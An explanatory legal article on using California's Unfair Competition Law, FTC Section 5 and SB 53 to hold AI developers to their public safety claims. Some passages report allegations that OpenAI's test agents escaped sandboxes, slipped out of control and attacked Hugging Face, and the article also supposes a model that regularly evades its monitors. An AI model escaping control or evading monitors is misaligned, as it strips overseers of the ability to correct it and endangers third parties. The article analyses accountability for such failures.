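# California's Unfair Competition Law and misleading AI safety claims

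## The law, and the proposal to apply it to AI safety claims

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is a consumer protection statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since 2023 lawyers, scholars and advocates have argued that the UCL, and similar laws elsewhere in the United States, can be used to hold AI developers to what they tell the public about safety. California matters most because many leading developers are based there. The argument reached court in November 2026, when the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly over its assurances about how it tested its models, and a coalition of nonprofits sued five developers under the same statute.

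### What the statute bans

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the core of the UCL, defines unfair competition as "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as well as misleading advertising. Courts treat the three adjectives as separate grounds, and a plaintiff needs only one. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the people it reaches, even if nobody meant to deceive them. It is unlawful if it breaks another federal, state or local law. It is unfair if, roughly, it does more harm than good or offends public policy.

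The Unfair Competition Law's wording is deliberately broad. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025) cites a 1962 court decision to explain that the broad language is meant to cover new kinds of deception as well as familiar ones. A statute that listed specific schemes would need amending whenever someone devised a new one.

Public prosecutors and private parties can both sue under the UCL, though private plaintiffs must meet extra conditions. Akin Gump's *California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL)*, a law firm's summary, describes greenwashing suits as a frequent use of the law. In these suits, plaintiffs accuse a company of misleading consumers about its products' effects on the environment. AI safety claims are fairly similar to environmental claims because consumers can inspect neither a developer's test results nor a factory's emissions.

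The federal counterpart to California's law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement in which, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, it says explicitly that AI products are not exempt. Much of the thinking about AI promises began with Section 5 and then spread to the states' own versions, which lawyers call UDAP laws (for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices").

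### What counts as a safety claim

A safety claim is any public statement by a developer about how dangerous its AI is, what safeguards it has, or what it will do to limit the risk. Developers make many such claims in very different settings.

The best-known safety commitments are the voluntary ones that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Some of the eight commitments are fairly concrete. The companies said they would attack their own models, with outside help, to find flaws ("red-teaming"), including biological, chemical and cyber dangers. They also said they would protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that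 make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Other commitments are much vaguer, such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

Safety frameworks are more detailed. In these published policies, developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will then apply. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, dates the practice to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own framework, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies also revise them unilaterally. Anyone claiming that a company broke its word must therefore first establish which version was in force.

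Developers publish model safety reports alongside particular models, describing how they tested each model and what they found. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 is an early example. These reports mostly describe past events, so their claims are easier to judge true or false than promises about the future.

Blog posts and executives' remarks also include many warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opens the nonprofits' suit, collects many of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended registration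 statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

People don't buy a chatbot because its maker warns that it might end the world, but such a warning can be evidence in a consumer protection case. If a company reassures its customers in one place and warns of disaster in another, the warning helps show what the company knew when it reassured them. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the advocacy group ControlAI, compares companies' statements with their later conduct. One entry contrasts Anthropic's statement that it would not advance the state of the art with its later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". ControlAI makes no legal argument, however, and several of its entries contrast a company's support for regulation with its lobbying, which may be hypocritical but is far from a false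 statement about a product.

### Why "voluntary" sounded like "unenforceable"

The obvious objection to suing over these safety claims is that the companies didn't have to make them. Someone who reads a safety pledge on a website has given nothing in return for it and so has no contract to enforce. No statute required developers to keep such pledges until January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Lily Li of the firm Metaverse Law explains the publication requirement in a survey of the state's new AI laws.

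The White House commitments came with no penalties and no monitoring. To find out what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met each one. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

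Those numbers are weaker legal evidence against the companies than they look. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public documentation, but the companies had agreed to publish documentation only in the commitment on public reporting. A company might guard its model weights very well without publishing how. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, therefore goes further than this scoring can support when it states flatly in its *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026) that each of the original seven companies failed to live up to its commitments.

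Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed only about 76 percent of the time. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. If two people who have studied the text for months disagree in about a quarter of cases on whether a company kept its word, a judge will have trouble too.

The text also gives defendants two possible defenses. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company whose next model fell short of GPT-4 had arguably promised nothing about that model. The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so a defendant could argue that SB 53 has now ended part of the promise.

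### From broken products to broken promises

The UCL appears in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper about AI that does not work. The paper examines 283 reported failures, including tools that misread medical images or wrongly flagged people for fraud. It argues that policy debates tend to assume AI works and then focus on its ethics, even though ordinary consumer law already covers products that don't do what the seller claims. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," it says. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, for example, the FTC does not have to show that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived.

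They wrote one sentence about the UCL, noting that it lets individuals seek an injunction (a court order to stop) against conduct that violates other laws, even where those laws give individuals no right to sue. This is the UCL's unlawful ground. They did not propose using the UCL against statements about catastrophic risk, and they called the fear of humans losing control of AI "extremely premature". That judgment looks weaker now, because in November 2026 the attorney general alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But their reasoning applies fairly well to statements about catastrophic risk too. A safeguard is a feature of a product, and if it fails to do what the developer said it would, the product does not work as claimed.

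A year later, the law firm Kelley Drye made the argument about promises in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a response to the White House announcement of July 2023. The article disputed the press coverage, which had treated the commitments as unenforceable. Officials of seven companies had publicly affirmed a list of principles, and some of the companies then repeated and expanded on them on their websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. According to the article, the states have virtually identical authority.

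The precedents came from privacy law. No federal statute required most websites to adopt the privacy policies they posted, yet the FTC brought hundreds of cases against companies over what those policies said. The Safe Harbor cases are an even closer precedent. Safe Harbor was a now-defunct program that let American companies receive personal data from the European Union if they declared that they followed certain privacy principles. Joining was optional, but the FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. It also acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own voluntary code.

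This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The FTC has said much the same about AI. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the agency warned companies that sell access to models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

The analogy is weaker in other respects. An investigator can look up whether a company belongs to a program, or check records to see whether it sold health data after promising not to, but can't verify in the same way whether it "prioritized" research on societal risks. Privacy promises also go to the people whose data is at stake, while the White House commitments went to the government and the public at large, and many customers will never have heard of them. The article conceded the vagueness but argued that at least the promises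 to test for listed risks and to report capabilities and limitations were definite enough to enforce. It also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom had to decide whether the theory holds.

### The states take it up

In the January 2025 advisory, California's attorney general reminded companies that the UCL applies to AI as it does to everything else, and gave examples of what may be illegal. These include claiming that an AI has a capability it lacks, and claiming without basis that a system is accurate, outperforms humans, is free from bias or "meets industry or other standards". The example about standards comes closest to covering a safety framework. Most of the examples concern sales talk and impersonation, and none concerns catastrophic risk. The advisory is only guidance on how the attorney general reads the law, and a court could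 read it differently.

Two months later Frazier (2025), in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?*, argued that state attorneys general should be the main enforcers. In Frazier's view, the federal government was preoccupied with winning the AI race and new state laws would take months or years to have an effect, whereas UDAP laws were already in force and did not depend on the technology. Frazier's example was Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces, a company whose software summarized patient records for hospitals. The Texas attorney general had alleged that the software was far less accurate than advertised, and the settlement required Pieces to correct its figures and make sure that hospital staff knew the software's limits. Pieces's claims were about accuracy, which can be measured, and Frazier did not discuss safety frameworks. Frazier also worried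 that many attorneys general's offices lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI, though New Jersey's office under Matthew Platkin was one of the exceptions. Platkin has since left office and is now the first lawyer named on the nonprofits' complaint.

That September, Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) raised a harder problem in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* UDAP laws typically react to harm and do not require anyone to audit a system or assess its risks in advance. They were writing about lending, but the problem is much worse for catastrophes, where enforcement afterwards is of little use. It is also the best reason to target safety claims in particular. A misleading statement can be challenged from the day a company makes it, so an attorney general who can show that a developer misdescribed its safeguards does not have to wait for them to fail.

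In *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety*, a position paper at a machine learning conference, Booth (2025) concluded that consumer protection laws in general can push businesses to build safer AI if governments enforce and strengthen them. Booth contrasted this with the view that AI safety needs an entirely new body of law.

The literature that argues specifically from safety frameworks to the UCL is thin. Most of what exists comes near the idea and stops short:

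- LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, has written that California would probably use the UCL to enforce AB 2013, a law that makes developers summarize their training data and has no enforcement provision of its own.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal advocacy group, defended that same law in a brief against Elon Musk's company xAI, which Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes. The brief dealt with commercial speech and consumer protection, but the subject was training data. LASST is now co-counsel in the nonprofits' suit.
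- A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that February. The group relied on SB 53, and OpenAI disputes the charge.
- Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its own UDAP law. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings.

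The idea reached the courts before scholars had worked it out in much detail. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, sealed environments strong enough to contain them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned of this from Hugging Face days later. The nonprofits instead quote the developers' warnings of catastrophe, say that the developers "are not wrong", and ask the court to stop them.

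## When a safety claim is misleading

The UCL's fraudulent ground fits safety claims most directly. It covers much more than fraud in the usual legal sense. In an ordinary California fraud case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant said something false, knew it was false or didn't care, and meant people to rely on it. The plaintiff must also have relied on it and lost something as a result. The UCL drops most of these requirements. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a case about a shoe company's public defense of its factories, the California Supreme Court majority explained that it is enough if "members of the public are likely to be deceived". Even a true statement can violate the law if it tends to mislead people.

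A claim can be misleading even if the seller honestly believed it. The California Supreme Court's *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2022) concerned a posthumous Michael Jackson album whose cover advertised nine unreleased tracks performed by Jackson. A buyer, Vera Serova, alleged that an imitator sang three of them. Sony may well have believed otherwise, since the man who supplied the tracks had vouched for them. The court held that a seller's ignorance does not turn an advertisement into specially protected speech, and observed that the First Amendment has long coexisted with "no-fault false advertising laws". In *California Supreme Court reaffirms strict liability for false advertising in Serova*, Tushnet (2022) calls this strict liability, which means that sellers are liable for misleading claims even if they were neither dishonest nor careless.

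A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its monitoring covers every AI agent can violate the UCL by saying so. To sue, private plaintiffs must show some reliance and loss of their own, but public prosecutors need not.

### The FTC's test

The UCL contains no specific definition of what is deceptive, as Steptoe's *California's Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act* (2026), a defense firm's annual review, points out. The FTC (1983) spelled out a fuller test for Section 5 in its *Policy Statement on Deception*. A practice is deceptive if:

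1. there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
2. it would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC's standard example of an unreasonable consumer is someone who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Judges in California cases are sometimes stricter with sellers. Steptoe describes a 2025 suit over candy called "Truffettes de France", which came from Canada. The judge let the suit proceed. In a case about an "oil-free" moisturizer, an appeals court let buyers sue as a group even though "oil" has no standard scientific definition. Sellers also win some of these cases. One judge found nothing deceptive about calling chips "100% Whole Grain" when they also contained a little of a corn derivative. The moisturizer case should worry AI developers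 most, because their own terms ("aligned", "robust", "safe") are not much better defined.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies don't advertise things their customers don't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. So a safety claim can be material even though people choose a chatbot mostly for how well it works.

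A developer could reply that safety here means the safety of the person using the product. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, its customers are in no more danger than anyone else, so the developer could argue that the risk doesn't affect what they buy. But in *Kasky*, the California Supreme Court said that labor practices matter to a significant segment of buyers, even though conditions in Nike's factories didn't endanger its customers. A plaintiff could presumably show that catastrophic risk matters to buyers too, with a survey if necessary.

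### What regulators have done about AI claims

Regulators have already brought such cases against AI companies over claims about how well their products work. The software company Pieces, which settled with Texas in 2024, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often its summaries of patient records contained a serious error) of less than one per 100,000. In a press release on the settlement, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no alternative error rate. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure.

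Pieces paid nothing. According to Sidley's *Rising AI Enforcement*, it agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates such metrics, and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows about or reasonably should know about. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces was allowed to have a third party substantiate its numbers instead of explaining them.

The evidence against Workado was much stronger. Workado claimed its tool could tell AI-generated text from human writing with over 98 percent accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing. On other AI-generated text, its accuracy was about 53 percent, hardly better than chance. The FTC's final order, approved 3-0, bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such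 tools without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to email eligible customers about the settlement.

The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes several claims that IntelliVision made about its facial recognition software. The company said the software was among the most accurate on the market, but a government laboratory had tested more than a hundred better algorithms. It said the software was trained on millions of faces, when the number was about 100,000. It also claimed "zero gender or racial bias", although error rates differed by sex and race, and it had too little evidence for its claim that a photo could not fool the software. The final order, from January 2025, generally lasts 20 years and forbids claims about accuracy or bias that the company can't support with proper testing.

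Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's separate statement on IntelliVision may be more useful for AI safety than the order itself. Ferguson noted that people disagree about what "bias" means, and he did not want the FTC to settle the matter. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he thought the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. By that reasoning, a developer that says it "monitors" its models without saying how would need evidence for each thing a reasonable reader might take the word to mean.

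That approach applies only partly in California. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a California appeals court held that a private plaintiff had to prove a homeopathic remedy seller's claims false or misleading, and refused to make the seller prove them true. California prosecutors can demand substantiation, but a nonprofit can't win just by pointing out that a developer has published no evidence.

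All three companies made claims about measurable product performance, and none of the cases involved catastrophic risk. A tester can measure a text detector's error rate by running it on ten thousand essays, but no comparable test can measure the chance that a model escapes human control. The safety claims most similar to those in the three cases are claims about a developer's own procedures, such as which tests it ran and which systems it monitored, because records can show whether they are true.

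### The likely defenses

A developer's lawyers would probably first argue that the claim is puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague to test. The FTC generally leaves such claims alone if ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. California courts draw a similar line. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar Satellite* (2003), an appeals court treated a satellite television company's claim of a "crystal clear" picture as a boast, but its claim about the number of channels as factual. CEB's *AI Washing*, a guide from California's continuing education organization for lawyers, applies the distinction to AI, treating "innovative" as usually puffery and "98% accurate" as potentially a factual claim.

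The puffery defense protects much of what developers say, but it is weaker when vague words appear alongside specific ones. The FTC once rejected it for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerations more believable. Similarly, a developer that calls its safeguards "industry-leading" above a list of tests it never ran can't rely on the phrase's vagueness as a defense.

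Aspirations and predictions ("we aim to", "we expect") get similar treatment. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not usually deceptive. But under the FTC's policy, an opinion is deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it or misrepresents what it is based on, or if listeners would reasonably take it as a statement of fact. Companies also get into trouble when they present a plan as a finished product. CEB gives the example of Apple, which agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement, without admitting wrongdoing, after customers complained that it had advertised Siri features their iPhones did not yet have.

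It is harder to tell whether a broken promise was misleading. Suppose a developer promises in March to test every model for six weeks, and means it, but releases one in October after only two weeks of testing. Under California's ordinary law of deceit, a promise is a lie only if the person making it has no intention of keeping it. The UCL doesn't require a lie, so a plaintiff can look instead at what people would have understood. If the company leaves the promise on its website after deciding to break it, every new reader gets a false picture of its current policy. Readers may also reasonably assume from the start that the company has the staff and procedures to keep its word, which is a claim about the present.

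This argument seems sound, but it has a large gap because a developer can announce a weaker policy before releasing the model. The fraudulent ground probably doesn't cover that change, however dangerous it is, unless the announcement is itself misleading or customers bought something relying on the old promise.

Silence about a known danger is often not deceptive. The FTC says that some omissions are lawful even if consumers would benefit from the information. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), car owners alleged that Honda had hidden an engine defect. A California appeals court rejected their UCL claim because Honda had said nothing to the contrary and had no duty to disclose the defect. But the owners had not alleged a safety hazard, which leaves some room to argue that a dangerous defect is different.

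The case against an omission is much stronger once a company has spoken about the subject. If a developer tells the public that it watches its models closely but leaves out that it knows one of them regularly evades the monitors, the omission makes the statement misleading. Disclosing the problem deep in a technical report may not be enough. The FTC's position is that accurate text may not remedy a false headline, and CEB likewise warns that a careful disclaimer in one document may not correct a misleading impression from another.

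Finally, a developer can argue that it wrote the statement for regulators or researchers and that no customer read it. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by that group's knowledge, so an advertisement to doctors has to be clear only to doctors. This helps the developer if the complaint is that laypeople misunderstood a technical report, but not if the report gives false test results, which would mislead experts too. Some of the experts are also customers. Pieces sold its products to hospitals and IntelliVision sold mostly to other manufacturers, and Sidley notes that selling only to businesses doesn't protect a developer. A confidential letter to a regulator is different because it isn't addressed to buyers.

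### Whether the First Amendment protects the claim

All of this assumes that the state may punish a misleading safety claim. The Constitution often protects false statements in political debate, and AI safety is a political subject. Commercial speech, which promotes what a business sells, has less protection, and none if it is false or misleading. A defendant would therefore try to show that its safety claims are part of a public debate.

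In *Kasky v. Nike*, critics had accused Nike's suppliers of abusing and underpaying workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university athletic directors that the workers received on average double the local minimum wage and that the factories obeyed health and safety laws. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL, alleging that these statements were false. Two lower courts dismissed the case because they saw the statements as part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court reversed them by 4 votes to 3, as FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky* recounts, but did not decide whether the statements were true.

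The majority looked at three factors:

- **The speaker** is someone in business, or acting for a business.
- **The intended audience** is actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to influence them.
- **The content** consists of factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

Nike's statements met all three. The California Supreme Court added that Nike's opinions on globalization remained fully protected, but that Nike could not shield false statements of fact by mixing them with opinions. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the question, so *Kasky* still governs in California.

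A safety framework fits these factors fairly well. The developer is in business, and the document describes its own operations. Business customers and reporters are important readers, along with regulators and researchers. The court said that a secondary purpose of influencing lawmakers does not exempt an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers. It is less clear that the developer publishes its framework to promote sales. This was easier to argue when frameworks were voluntary, but a developer can now say that it publishes one because SB 53 requires it to.

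Musk's xAI has made this argument about AB 2013, the training-data law, which it says it has no economic motive to obey. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) replied in a brief that manufacturers don't want to disclose drug interactions either, and that courts still treat such disclosures as commercial speech. The brief also cites a federal appeals decision, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which distinguished a social media company's existing content policies from its opinions about them. The policies may be commercial speech, but the opinions are not. By that reasoning, "we test for biological risks before release" would probably be commercial speech, while the developer's view of how much biological risk society should accept would not. The brief is an advocate's argument, though, and the xAI case is about whether California may compel disclosures, not whether it may punish misleading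 ones. (SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements.)

An essay by a chief executive fits the definition of commercial speech much less well. The author speaks for a business, but the readers may be mostly legislators, other researchers and the general public, and most of the essay is likely to consist of forecasts and policy proposals. The trial judge in *Serova* treated the album cover as commercial speech but an open letter to fans as noncommercial. A lawyer for Jackson's estate had written the letter before the album came out, defending the disputed tracks and listing experts who believed Jackson had sung them. Serova did not appeal the ruling on the letter, so the higher court never reviewed it. A judge would probably read an executive's essay sentence by sentence and allow a suit only over factual statements about the company's own conduct that were meant to attract customers.

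The dissenters in *Kasky* thought the approach unfair. Justice Ming Chin wrote that Nike's critics could exaggerate with little risk, while Nike faced strict liability for any factual mistake in its reply. Similarly, an activist doesn't violate the UCL by calling an AI company's safeguards worthless, but the company has to be careful when it says they work.

The majority's two main answers were that a company can easily check facts about its own operations, and that it will keep speaking because it wants to make a profit, even if the law punishes falsehoods. The first answer applies well to claims about monitoring and testing, but less well to claims about how a model will behave, which the developer itself may not understand. Still, the court held in *Serova* that a claim doesn't stop being commercial because it is hard to verify. The second answer is weaker for AI developers than it was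 for Nike, which had to answer the accusations or lose customers. A developer can sell many subscriptions without publishing detailed safety tests. If detailed claims lead to lawsuits and vague ones don't, some developers will choose to be vague. Mandatory disclosure under SB 53 limits this problem but doesn't remove it, since developers still write their own frameworks.

### Four invented sentences

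The following sentences are invented, and no developer is known to have published them in this form. Suppose each appears on the website where a developer sells its model.

"We take safety seriously" is puffery. Nobody can test it, and a judge would probably dismiss a suit based on it alone. It could still matter as background if the same page made specific false claims, because it would encourage readers to believe them.

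**"Every test agent is monitored at all times."** This is the easiest of the four to challenge. It is a factual statement about the present, it allows no exceptions, and the developer's own logs should show whether it is true. One agent that ran unmonitored for a weekend would make it false, even if the company didn't know. The developer might argue that "monitored" meant only that software recorded the agents' actions. But many readers would take it to mean that someone, or at least an automated system, was checking the records and could step in. Under Ferguson's approach, the developer would need evidence to support the claim on that reading too. The developer could also argue that customers don't care about test agents. That is a more serious argument, but the FTC would presume that an express safety claim is material.

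Suppose a developer's website says, "We will not release a model at risk level X without safeguard Y." If the developer releases such a model without the safeguard while the promise is still on the site, a plaintiff has a good case that the page misled people about the company's policy. Internal messages showing that managers had already decided to ignore the promise would strengthen the case. But the developer usually decides for itself which risk level a model has reached, so it can rate the model one level lower and say that the promise never applied. The plaintiff would then have to show that the rating was dishonest or that the company had departed from the method it said it used.

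The sentence "We expect our safeguards to hold" describes only what the company expected, so a failed safeguard does not make it false. The UCL doesn't ordinarily require proof of what the speaker believed, but strict liability makes little difference here because the statement is about the company's belief. A plaintiff would therefore want the internal test results. If the safeguards had failed in half the company's own tests, either the company didn't expect them to hold or it lacked the decent basis that readers would have assumed it had. If the tests had gone well and the safeguards failed anyway, a claim on the fraudulent ground would probably fail, however much damage followed.

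## Broken rules and unfair conduct: Section 5, SB 53 and the other two grounds

A developer can break its own safety rules, or run a dangerous experiment, without telling the public anything false. The UCL's fraudulent ground is of little use against such conduct, but the unlawful and unfair grounds don't require a misleading statement, so in principle they can cover it.

### How the UCL borrows other laws

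When a business breaks some other law, the UCL's unlawful ground makes that violation a separate wrong with its own remedies. Courts call this borrowing, and almost any law can be borrowed. Steptoe's examples include Navy purchasing rules, nursing home regulations and a county ordinance on raw milk. But the rule does have to be law, and in 2024 a federal judge refused to let a plaintiff borrow a federal agency's "supervisory guidance", which had no legal force. A pledge made at the White House has no legal force either, so breaking one isn't unlawful in this sense.

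A plaintiff can borrow a law that doesn't itself let private parties sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the plaintiff accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to minors, which is a crime. The California Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the plaintiff was enforcing the UCL, not the Penal Code. A year later, in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, the court held that borrowing fails if another law actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct, but not merely because the other law provides no private suit.

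The California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) shows how hard it can be to prove that a legislature has barred a UCL suit. For about ten years, customers could sue banks for damages under the federal Truth in Savings Act, which governs disclosures about bank accounts. Congress then repealed that right. Bank of America customers sued under the UCL instead, basing their claim on violations of the same act, and the bank objected that Congress had ruled out private enforcement. The court agreed that nobody may use the UCL to "plead around" a legislature's decision to forbid private suits. But it let the case proceed because Congress had kept a clause preserving consistent state laws, and the customers wanted restitution and an injunction, not damages.

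In *Zhang v. Superior Court*, decided the same day, the court held that a policyholder could sue an insurer under the UCL even though part of the Insurance Code barred private suits. The policyholder had also accused the insurer of false advertising and bad faith, which are illegal independently of that part of the code. The law firm Seyfarth reads the two cases as a win for defendants on the general rule and for plaintiffs on the exceptions, which seems right. Judges are still generous in letting plaintiffs borrow other laws. In *Lee v. Foris Dax* (2025), for example, a federal judge let the victim of a cryptocurrency scam borrow anti-money-laundering rules that private citizens generally can't enforce.

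### Section 5 and the FTC

Private parties can't sue under Section 5 itself. Under the reasoning in *Rose*, they can probably base a UCL claim on a violation of it, since the FTC Act doesn't stop states from banning the same conduct. They would gain little, because the UCL already bans deceptive practices. The main reason to try is that the FTC requires companies to substantiate their claims, but a judge might well see that as an attempt to avoid *King Bio*, which requires private plaintiffs to prove that a claim is false.

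The FTC can bring its own case and order a company to stop, or ask a federal court to do so, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does something the agency has already ruled illegal in another company's case.

The FTC also has a harder time getting money back for customers than it used to. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency couldn't obtain refunds through its power to seek injunctions. It can still seek them by a slower route, but it must first win a final order in its own proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that overstated its monitoring but sincerely believed its claims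 would probably owe nothing.

The FTC's interest in catastrophic risk is recent. In *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (January 2025), FTC staff said extinction risk was not among the agency's immediate concerns and focused on harms such as fraud, surveillance and discrimination. By the autumn of 2026, the agency had confirmed an investigation into possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later in October. Subpoenas are only requests for evidence, and the FTC may never bring a case.

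The FTC could also hinder California. In its proposed policy statement of July 2026, the agency argues that Section 5 preempts, or overrides, some state AI laws. The argument goes back to an executive order of December 2025, in which President Trump told the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a developer can't obey such a law without deceiving its users.

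This theory has problems. Congress put no clause in Section 5 displacing state consumer law, and states have enforced their own versions for decades. A policy statement is also only the agency's view of the law, which judges needn't adopt. Even if the theory is right, it would barely affect a UCL suit over safety claims. Such a suit would require a developer to stop misleading people about its safeguards, as Section 5 already does, and wouldn't change what the model tells users. A new act of Congress would be a much bigger threat to these suits.

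### Borrowing SB 53

SB 53 is a much better law to borrow, because California's legislature wrote it for these companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

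Such a developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. The framework must also explain, among other things, how the developer sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

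SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. There is an exception for statements that a developer makes in good faith, as long as they are reasonable in context. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

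SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to comply with the framework, so a developer that breaks its framework through an honest misreading has still broken the law. The exception also gives no clear protection against a claim under the UCL's fraudulent ground. As Steptoe explains, a defense to the borrowed law is normally a defense to the unlawful claim too. A reasonable mistake would therefore defeat a claim that borrows SB 53's ban. But the exception only exempts the statement from that ban and does not clearly permit it. A plaintiff could still argue, without relying on SB 53, that the statement was likely to deceive, and good faith is no defense to that claim.

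SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk by all frontier developers, but its penalties apply only to large ones, those with revenues above $500 million. A smaller developer that lies about the dangers of its model therefore breaks SB 53 but owes no fine under it, and the UCL may be the most practical way to enforce the ban against it.

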